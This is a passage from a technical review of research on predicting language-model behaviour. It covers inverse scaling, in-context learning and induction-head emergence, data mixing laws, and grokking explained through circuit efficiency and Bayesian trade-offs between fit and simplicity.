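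Their explanation is that a chain of thought is itself generated text, so a bias toward probable wording can cause errors at any step. The model may also favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-sounding answer. They could not check either idea directly because OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden. However, they cite *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a study of other models on single-word shift ciphers, as evidence that probability affects written-out reasoning too.

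Later studies provide less direct evidence about these predictions because they change more than frequency. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lengthened easy problems until models, including o1, began to fail. It attributes some of the failures to unfamiliar vocabulary and to statements that are rare in mathematical word problems, such as two people switching their apples. It attributes others to losing details in long inputs and having to keep track of too much, which many systems would find hard whatever their training objective.

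*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies the comparison of common and rare tasks to programming. It tests five frontier models on 80 problems in each of five obscure programming languages. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as these languages. The problems are solvable because each language can in principle express any program, but a low score could mean that a language is awkward to use as well as unfamiliar. The cipher test avoids this ambiguity because a shift of 12 takes the same work as a shift of 13.

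### Tasks on which larger models do worse

McCoy and colleagues predicted how a given model's performance would differ between tasks. The same reasoning leads to a bolder prediction, that performance on some tasks will get worse as models grow. A larger model has a lower loss, so it imitates its training text better. If imitating that text leads to the wrong answer, the larger model should give that answer more often.

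The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which performance worsens with scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports this pattern on 11 datasets from the contest. McKenzie's team identified four possible causes by analysing these datasets and examples from earlier research, so the causes are explanations of known results, not advance predictions.

One cause is that a model repeats a memorised sequence when the prompt asks for something else. For example, it is told to change the ending of a famous quotation but gives the usual one. Another is that it imitates undesirable patterns in its training data. A third is that the model does an easier task contained within the intended one, called a distractor. The last is that the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

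Hindsight neglect, one of the contest's tasks, shows how correct examples can mislead. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so the right answer is no, even if the person happened to win. In the prompt's examples, however, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome both fit. In the test question, the two rules give different answers. A model that is better at picking up patterns from its prompt may therefore be more likely to judge by the outcome, which is the wrong rule.

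Errors similar to the cipher errors also appeared in the contest. When asked to repeat a sentence that contained a typing mistake, models often corrected the mistake. They wrote the likely text instead of the requested text, much as "changed" replaced "chanted" in the cipher example.

### When the trend reverses

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which came out before McKenzie's full account, found that on six of the 11 tasks accuracy fell with model size and then rose again in sufficiently large models. Extending the falling curves would have predicted the wrong direction for those six. McKenzie's team also mentions inverted-U curves, where performance improves at first and then declines.

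Bayes' rule gives one way to see how a U-shape can arise. Growth may strengthen the pull of the common answer, but it may also improve the model's grasp of what the prompt asks for. In the "owl" example, the right answer wins only if the evidence for it outweighs the prior against it. With invented figures for three model sizes:

| Model | Evidence for the right answer | Prior for the wrong answer | Chance of the right answer |
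|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 50% |
| Medium | 45 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 31% |
| Large | 1,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 83% |

The pull towards the wrong answer grows at every step, yet accuracy recovers. A forecaster who correctly identified that pull would still have been wrong about the large model. To predict even the direction of the curve, the forecaster needs to know how fast the values in each column grow. The cipher predictions avoid this problem because they compare two conditions within one model. If the model's grasp of the task is the same in both, the more probable answer has the advantage however strong the prior is.

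The balance also depends on the prompt. In the 2022 paper, a single worked example was enough to make the accuracy curve flat or U-shaped on every task that had shown inverse scaling. When the prompt also included intermediate reasoning steps, accuracy on many of the U-shaped tasks rose with model size throughout. Each task needed its own examples and steps, written by hand, so this isn't a general solution. Still, a prediction that larger models will do worse on a task is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

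Extra reasoning can also make models less accurate, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows on tasks constructed to test this. A forecast that more reasoning will overcome a distractor therefore has the same gap as the original forecasts about size, because it includes an effect that helps the model but omits harmful effects that may grow alongside it.

Performance still declines with model size on some problems in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse, in four model families ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. On these problems the smaller Llama models score 48 to 68 per cent and the larger ones 41 to 54 per cent. The size of that gap is weak evidence, because the problems were chosen because larger models did worse on them. They make up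 only about 4 to 11 per cent of each benchmark. If the title is accurate and brevity constraints reverse the ranking, the prompt again affects which models do better.

Researchers could estimate part of the balance in advance. With open models, they can measure the prior at each model size as the probability of each candidate answer when the prompt omits both the coded message and the question. It is harder to extrapolate how well a larger model will interpret the task. If that ability depends on a circuit that forms abruptly, as copying does in the Pythia models, the smaller models may show only the decline.

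## Predictions from the mix of training data

Two models with the same objective and architecture can end up with different abilities if their training data differ. Forecasts based only on the next-word objective don't account for this because they hold the training text fixed, but simple statistics of the data predict some of the differences in ability.

### Memorising or using the context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the training data for a task that a model could solve either by memorising or by in-context learning, to see which strategy it would learn. The task used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a final drawing whose label the model had to supply.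 Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight drawings, so the model could copy its label from there.

After training, the team tested each strategy separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, randomly labeled 0 and 1, and asked it to label another drawing of one of them. To test memory, they asked it to label a training character that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

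In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences grew, and memorising got worse. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Neither property alone was enough to produce in-context learning. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. In that case, the model can tell which label applies only from the context. More surprisingly, in-context learning improved when the drawings of each character varied more. This variation made both strategies harder, but it impaired memorising more.

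Some models learned to use the context early in training but gradually shifted towards memorising. Forecasts therefore need to cover whether an ability will last as well as whether it will appear.

No model had yet kept both strategies. Chan and colleagues expected that skewed data might allow this, because a model could memorise the common characters but would still need the context for the rare ones. They made the frequency of the $x$th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, which is called a Zipfian distribution. When α was zero, all characters were equally common and the models used only the context. When α was large, the models only memorised the common characters. When α was 1, they did both well. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to vary with the training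 set-up.

The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to use context when trained on the same data, even with matched size and depth. The team based their guesses on properties of natural language and tested them in the same paper, on 12-layer transformers that classified images. The results support a forecast that burstier data with more rare items should favour in-context learning, but they don't show how much burstiness a language model needs.

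### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied a similar question quantitatively for language models in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, and also examined Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. Using Olsson's test on repeated random tokens, they scored each attention head by how strongly it attended to the token it should copy. They defined the emergence point as the point when the best head's score began to rise.

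They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text passages the model processes before each parameter update, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in each passage. The number of updates before induction heads emerge is roughly

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent, because each update uses twice as much text. Model size was not a significant predictor, so it is not in the equation.

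Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Part of that correlation is automatic, since both counts come from multiplying a number of updates by B and C. It also measures how well the equation fits, which is a weaker test than forecasting new combinations of batch size and context length. Repeating six combinations with two more random seeds each gave very similar emergence points. The models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, although the paper describes this range as more than three orders of magnitude.

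The equation seems to conflict with Baherwani's finding that larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier. But Baherwani's team timed when the correct token became the model's top answer. In the run that Aoyama and colleagues plotted, this kind of accuracy rose later than the attention scores, so larger models may just turn the right attention into the right answer sooner. Muşat and colleagues found that longer inputs delay induction heads, whereas in the equation longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed to form them. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context slows learning by giving the model more places to search, but in ordinary text it also supplies more tokens and more repeated word pairs per update.

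The equation says when induction heads form, assuming that they do. In web text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form at all. Whether they form depends on two statistics of repeated word pairs. Frequency, F, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the passage. Reliability, R, is how often the token that followed it the first time follows it again. The team trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of F and R. The fitted boundary, where the best head reaches half the maximum score, is

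$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

For a copying head to form, a repeated token must be followed by the same token as before about 89 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent of tokens are repeats, but only 20 per cent of the time if half are. The first case contains less than a tenth as many repeated pairs as the second, so a forecaster cannot rely on the number of repeated pairs alone. Reliability matters more, presumably because a head that copies is usually wrong when reliability is low.

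Skewed word frequencies, which let Chan's models learn both strategies, mattered mainly near this boundary. With F at 0.1 and R at 0.3, models formed induction heads only when the text combined a Zipfian distribution, word categories, and a dependence of each word on the one before. Without that dependence, models formed no induction heads by the attention measure, even when repetition was very frequent and reliable, although other measures showed partial copying.

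Earlier emergence does not always mean a lower final loss. Induction heads formed earlier as the batch size grew, but the final loss fell only up to a batch size of 64 and then rose.

### Fitting the loss to the proportions

Developers rarely control the statistics of word pairs directly. They choose how much text to take from each source, or domain, such as web pages, books or computer code. A data mixing law is a formula that predicts the loss from these proportions. The usual procedure is:

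1. Train small models on a range of mixtures.
2. Measure each model's loss on held-out text from the domains of interest.
3. Fit a formula for the loss as a function of the proportions.
4. Solve for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.
5. Train a larger model on that mixture and compare it with models trained on other mixtures.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use an exponential formula for the loss on domain i:

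$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the proportion of domain j, and $c_i$ is the part of the loss on domain i that no change of mixture can remove. The constant $t_{ij}$ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means that it lowers that loss. The team avoided a power law because it would predict an infinite loss on any domain missing from the training data. The real loss stays moderate because models generalise between domains.

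Suppose a developer trains on code and web text, with a share r of code, and fits these invented formulas:

$$L_{\text{code}} = 1.0 + 1.2\,e^{-3r} \qquad L_{\text{web}} = 2.6 + 0.6\,e^{-3(1-r)}$$

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.567 | 2.663 | 2.115 |
| 0.50 | 1.268 | 2.734 | 2.001 |
| 0.62 | 1.187 | 2.792 | 1.989 |
| 0.75 | 1.126 | 2.883 | 2.005 |

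The average is lowest at $r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln(1.2/0.6)$, or about 0.62, where a little more code would reduce the loss on code by exactly as much as it raised the loss on web text. If the developer gives web text three times as much weight as code, the best share of code falls to 0.43. With equal weights, the average changes by less than 0.02 nats between shares of 0.50 and 0.75, so a small fitting error could move the recommended share a long way but would raise the average only slightly.

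Ye's team tested the formula on mixtures of code, books and web text, fitting it to 24 mixtures and predicting the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on code and under 0.01 on books and web text. Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses would have given errors of 0.88 on code and at least 0.10 on the other two. Predicting losses for a new mixture is easier than predicting them for a larger model, because proportions lie between zero and one and a new mixture usually falls among those already tried. Ye's team acknowledges that many other formulas would also do well.

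To choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model, they first extrapolated the small runs to more training steps and a larger size, then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained for 48 per cent more steps on the default mixture. *RegMix* uses less compute. It fits a regression to 512 models of only a million parameters each, then trains a billion-parameter model on the mixture with the best predicted result. This works only if good mixtures for tiny models are also good for large ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lists limited transfer between models among the field's open problems.

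### Mixtures and model size

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the proportions to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i r_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

In this additive version, the mixture has its own term, so the best mixture is the same for every model size N and number of tokens D. In a second version, called the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

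The team fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The average error was about 1.4 per cent for the additive law and 1.3 per cent for the joint law. Errors varied widely by domain, with the additive law off by 0.3 per cent on C4 web text and 4.5 per cent on Wikipedia. The joint law halved the Wikipedia error but doubled the error on code. An error of 1.4 per cent on a loss of 2 nats is 0.028 nats, about the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the laws are too imprecise to show which of two similar models is better. Choosing a mixture needs less precision, because errors that affect all mixtures equally cancel out.

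The small runs together used about four times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run. The team later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the laws, far fewer than they had used. The compute for the small runs also matters less if the final model trains for much longer.

The capacity-aware law of Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, links mixture and size more tightly:

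$$L(r,M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

M is the model size, and $s_i$ is the total share of a hidden domain i, such as factual recall, across all the mixture's sources. The formula follows from the assumption that training divides a model's limited capacity among hidden domains to minimise the total loss.

The best mixture shifts as M grows because each term can shrink at its own rate. For example, if two hidden domains have $\alpha_i = 1$ and terms of equal weight in a small model, the best split for that model is half and half. If β is 0.3 for the first domain and 0.2 for the second, the first domain's best share falls to about 44 per cent in a model 100 times larger. In the law that Li's team fitted, the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the shares of maths and code fall.

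They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest had 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active at a time. They added a fitted curve that converts losses on many kinds of text into benchmark accuracy, and used both to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. These are the weighted averages of its scores on seven benchmarks:

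| How the mixture was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2% |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 52.6% |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 51.9% |
| Best mixture for small models | 51.4% |
| By hand | 49.6% |

The first two rows are close, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the laws were fitted to different sets of runs. Li and colleagues fitted their own law to runs concentrated at the smallest and largest sizes, which they had found gave lower errors, and fitted the other laws to evenly spread runs. There is stronger evidence that predicted mixtures beat the hand-designed one, since every method's mixture did so by at least 1.8 points.

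### Why the laws hold

Adding code to the training data changes the loss on books, but a fitted formula doesn't explain why. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive this effect from competition for capacity. They build on the quantization model, which treats knowledge as separate skills that a network learns in order of frequency. All domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so if the share of code rises, rare coding skills reduce the training loss more and displace rare skills from other domains.

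Competition alone leads to a false prediction. Training already divides capacity in the way that minimises the loss on the training mixture. The best training mixture would therefore always match the text on which the developer wants the model to do well, and in practice it often doesn't. Dai and Zheng resolve this by adding noise, since a model learns a skill imperfectly from few examples. The loss on domain i becomes

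$$L_i \approx c_i\,x_i^{-b_i} + \frac{A_i}{(D\,r_i)^{a_i}} + E_i$$

where $x_i$ is how far down the domain's list of skills the model gets, which depends on every domain's proportion. $D\,r_i$ is the number of training tokens from domain i. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn.

They prove this for a form of linear regression, so for transformers it is a hypothesis. They tested it on 64 existing models with a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, the average error was 1.5 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for Shukor's additive law and 7.0 per cent for Ye's exponential law. The absolute errors were closer, at 0.034, 0.052 and 0.059. For 17 domains, the theory needs 85 fitted constants, while the additive law needs 595.

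In a more demanding test, Dai and Zheng fitted their formula only to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model. That model reached a lower loss than one trained on the mixture that was best for the smaller models. It matched a model trained on a mixture chosen with the additive law, even though Shukor's team had fitted that law to data including billion-parameter runs.

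### Where the forecasts fail

Some interactions between domains don't fit the formulas. Under the exponential law, the loss on a domain can only rise or only fall as the developer shifts the mixture steadily from one domain to another, so the law can't describe a case where a little code helps a model with prose but a lot of code displaces too much of the prose. Ye's team can partly get round this by treating the test text as a blend of hidden domains and adding up several exponentials. Even when the formula is adequate, its constants can be wrong. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods set them inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent, and proposed re-estimating them throughout training.

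Scarce data are another problem, because a developer who wants them to make up a large share of the mix has to repeat them. If a developer has a billion tokens of German and wants German to make up 20 per cent of a 100-billion-token run, the model will see each German text 20 times. Shukor's law assumes an endless supply of fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) uses Shukor's law as a baseline, with every repeat counted as new text, and proposes a law that accounts for the repetition.

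Small changes in proportion could also suddenly change what a model memorises. In the simplest version of Dai and Zheng's theory, a model either learns a skill or doesn't. Suppose it has room for any fact that makes up at least one in 100,000 of its training examples, and a small dataset contains 1,000 equally common facts. If the dataset is 0.5 per cent of the mixture, each fact makes up one in 200,000 examples and the model learns none of them. At 2 per cent, each makes up one in 50,000 and the model learns them all, provided they take up little of its capacity. A larger model with room for rarer facts would learn the dataset's facts at a smaller share.

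A smooth formula fitted to mixtures below the threshold would not predict the jump. Li and colleagues take their view of capacity from a 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues whose title states that data mixing "can induce phase transitions in knowledge acquisition". However, the capacity-aware law is smooth in both the proportions and the model size.

A mixture can also lower the loss without producing the best abilities. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. For one, they chose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss on the training domains. For another, they minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use in post-training. CORE is a group of standard tasks, for which the table gives the median score:

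| Mixture | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training domains | 56 | 32 |
| Lowest loss on OpenHermes | 58 | 37 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 |
| The dataset's own proportions | 52 | 25 |

The first model had the lowest average loss on the training domains, as predicted, but the second did better on both measures. The two scored the same on HellaSwag. The team had picked OpenHermes because they expected its loss to track performance on later tasks better. The results are consistent with this, but there was only one model per mixture. A forecaster can use a mixing law to find the proportions that minimise the loss on a chosen text, but still has to choose a text whose loss reflects the ability they want to predict.

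## Predictions from the balance of fit and simplicity

Chan's image models could label a drawing from memory or by copying a label from the context, and the training data influenced which they did. When two strategies work on the training data, a forecaster needs a rule to predict which one training will favour. Two research groups have written such a rule as a formula that weighs how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. Each group derived new predictions from its formula and confirmed them, though only in very small models.

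### Why a network generalises late

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power and colleagues discovered this in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, where totals wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If they wrap at 113, there are 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on some of these soon gets all the training sums right but still gets most of the others wrong. After much more training, it gets the others right too. This is puzzling because its training accuracy was already perfect, so there seems to be nothing left to learn.

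Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the change to what remains of the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The second term, weight decay, is a penalty that grows with the parameter norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

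The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right answer's logit is 5 higher than all the others, its probability is 57 per cent and the surprise is 0.56 nats. If it is 10 higher, the probability is 99.5 per cent and the surprise is 0.005 nats. Larger logits can therefore lower the cross-entropy loss even when the network already picks the right answer every time. They usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises.

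Circuit efficiency is the size of the logits that a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. If two circuits both get the training data right, the total loss falls when the optimiser strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. According to Varma and colleagues, a memorising circuit forms first because it is quick to learn. A general circuit forms more slowly, and if it is more efficient, it gradually replaces the memorising circuit and test accuracy rises.

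The team checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, where training could change only the strength of each table. The test loss fell late when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn than the memorising one. It never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both were equally quick to learn.

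### A critical dataset size

Whether the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit depends on the amount of data. If a researcher adds a sum to the training set, the general circuit already computes it and needs no extra parameter norm, but the memorising circuit needs more norm to store it. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the general circuit needs 1,000 units of squared norm and the memorising circuit needs one unit per example. The memorising circuit is then more efficient below 1,000 examples, and the general circuit is more efficient above that. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 1,000. The memorising circuit's norm doesn't have to grow linearly for this argument to hold, as long as it grows and the general circuit's doesn't.

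Two new behaviours follow from the idea of a critical size. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. In semi-grokking, a network trained near the critical size makes a late jump to middling accuracy, because neither circuit dominates. Varma's team tested four predictions:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
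| More data makes memorising less efficient but leaves the general circuit's efficiency unchanged | Compare networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, with networks that have generalised | Confirmed, with large differences between random seeds |
| Ungrokking sets in sharply around a critical size | Train on all the sums, then continue on subsets of various sizes | On small subsets, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero |
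| Accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Repeat the ungrokking test at several strengths | The curves almost coincided |
| Semi-grokking can occur | Train 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums | At least six ended at middling accuracy |

Ungrokking is the most striking result because it happened without new training material, which often makes networks forget old skills. The smaller dataset contained only sums that the network already got right. The team also found ungrokking on nine other tasks, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

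The evidence for semi-grokking is weaker. The theory also allowed one circuit to take over completely at the critical size, so not finding semi-grokking would not have refuted it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the data) before generalising fully, and the team suspects that some of the six runs would have done the same with more training.

All these networks were one-layer transformers with roughly 230,000 parameters, calculated from their layer sizes. The same paper presented both the predictions and the results, but nobody seems to have reported ungrokking or semi-grokking before, so the team was not explaining known results.

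The critical size depended on where training started. One network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70 per cent with around 2,000 sums, while ungrokking networks ended at that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the balance of fit and simplicity alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. On small datasets, networks that started from the general solution also ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters, so the randomly started networks had not found the best available solution. The formula identifies the solution with the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

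### Other explanations of grokking

The theory relies on weight decay, but networks can grok without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent also mildly favours efficient circuits. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that, without weight decay, networks that had generalised lost the ability after about 10 million steps, even though their dataset had not shrunk. The efficiency theory doesn't predict this, although the case lies outside its assumptions.

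The strength of weight decay also affects whether a network generalises at all within a limited training run. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that grokking on addition modulo 97 occurred only within a narrow range of strengths and failed above and below it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks of 100,000 to 960,000 parameters for up to 150,000 steps. Nearly all of them generalised when weight decay was 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1.

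Kataria conjectures that memorising is a stable solution when weight decay is below about 1.0. That would conflict with Varma's theory, because even the smallest addition dataset had about 3,800 sums, well above the critical size in Varma's transformers. But the networks may have reached the step limit before they could generalise. In Kataria's fitted formula, reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes generalisation take about 4.4 times as long. A network that needed 40,000 steps at the higher strength would need about 175,000 at the lower one and would count as a failure. Kataria also tracked the parameter norm in 14 runs with delayed generalisation, and in all of them it fell between memorisation and generalisation, typically to 42 per cent of its earlier value. Varma's theory would predict this fall if a more efficient circuit replaced a less efficient one.

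Some researchers attribute grokking to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss caused by the optimiser. Varma and colleagues reply that most of their networks grokked without such spikes. Others attribute it to initial parameters so large that the network memorises before weight decay has shrunk them enough to allow generalisation. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, since it gives another reason why the general circuit might be slow to form. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) lists further accounts. In one, the network switches from a "lazy" regime, where its internal features barely change, to a "rich" one, where it learns new features. In another, which is close to Varma's view, the parameter norm gradually falls while the network continues to fit the training data perfectly.

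Varma's theory assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn but does not explain why. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately in two-layer transformers. They timed how long each model took to fit random labels, which it can only memorise, and how long it took to generalise on modular division. Small models generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data. A delay appeared at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a consistent offset. Memorising took approximately

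$$T_{\text{mem}} = 12.07\,e^{11.1 f}\ \text{epochs}$$

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the memorised data would fill. A dataset that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise, while one that would fill a tenth takes about 37. Larger models therefore memorise the same data sooner, and beyond a certain size they do so before they generalise.

Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times to tasks with a modulus of up to 139. They extrapolated from these formulas to predict that above a modulus of about 168, no model size would show a delay in all ten of its seeds. The prediction held for every size they tried at 197 and 199, though they caution that 168 is not an exact boundary.

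### Two ways to predict from an urn

A network that learns in context can go from generalising to memorising, the reverse of grokking, as some of Chan's models did. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this change. The team trained small transformers on a limited set of tasks. In the simplest version, each task was an urn containing balls of several colours in fixed proportions. The team randomly generated between 4 and 4,096 urns before training. Each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and the model had to predict the next colour.

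The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It weights each urn by how probable that urn makes the balls drawn so far, then averages the urns' proportions using those weights. The generalising predictor assumes that the urn could have any proportions, all equally likely beforehand. It gives colour k the probability

$$\frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of balls of that colour among the n drawn so far, and m is the number of colours. (The paper's appendix prints the denominator without m, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one.)

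Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent, and all the other balls are blue. After two red draws and a blue one, the first urn is four times as likely as the second to be the source. The memorising predictor gives the next ball a 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68, per cent chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it a chance of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

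If the balls come from a new urn with 60 per cent red, 100 draws might produce 60 red and 40 blue. The memorising predictor then assigns almost all its probability to the first training urn, so it puts the chance that the next ball is red at 80 per cent. The generalising predictor puts it at 59.8 per cent. The memorising predictor has the lower average loss on the training urns, but only the generalising predictor works on new ones.

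### Evidence against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one predictor over the other. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here N is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, defined as the lengths in bits of their shortest programs. The memorising program has to contain a table of all the urns, so $K_M$ grows as the team adds urns.

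The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models. A positive α means each further step adds less evidence than the one before, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ scales the evidence. The transformer's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the memorising predictor has a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1 and $\Delta L$ = 0.1, and a complexity term of 20, the formula becomes $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 20$:

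| Training steps | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | under 0.01% |
| 36,100 | −1 | 27% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 44,100 | 1 | 73% |
| 90,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The simpler predictor dominates at first. The evidence for memorising builds up throughout training, but the model's behaviour changes mostly in a short period around the point where memorising overtakes the simpler predictor.

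The formula also helps to explain why grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. In modular addition, both circuits get every training answer right, so the simpler one eventually has the advantage. The urn sequences, by contrast, come from the training urns, so memorising those urns lowers the training loss further than the general rule can.

Two earlier findings, as Wurgaft and colleagues describe them, fit the same formula. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of linear regression tasks, in which the model must work out from examples how inputs determine an output. The transformers behaved like the memorising predictor until the number of tasks passed a critical value, the task-diversity threshold, after which they behaved like ridge regression, a standard general method. Singh and colleagues showed that in-context learning on a classification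 task can be transient, appearing during training and later fading. In the formula, adding tasks makes η smaller and further training makes it larger, and both the threshold and the fading occur where η crosses zero.

Varma and colleagues report that in Singh's experiments the in-context ability faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. They suggest that copying from the context is a general circuit, and that weight decay favours this circuit once the dataset is large enough.

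### How the formula fared

Wurgaft's team tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classification, using transformers with internal representations only 64 numbers wide. They used 72 set-ups, each with 11 training runs that differed in the number of tasks. For each set-up, they fitted the formula's three constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of training steps and task numbers, then tested it on the rest.

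The formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly on both the fitted and the held-out conditions. Across the set-ups, it explained 97 per cent of the variation in outputs on regression, had an agreement of 0.92 with the outputs on classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them on urns. It used no information about the networks' weights. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so these results are weaker evidence that the formula would predict the outputs of much longer runs.

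Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which memorising takes over:

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented example, N* is 40,000. Suppose that doubling the number of urns raises the complexity term from 20 to 30 and reduces $\Delta L$ from 0.1 to 0.08, because a larger set of urns more closely resembles the full range of possible urns. N* then rises to about 141,000, so doubling the number of urns multiplies the number of steps before memorising takes over by about 3.5. The team predicted that this number of steps would generally grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

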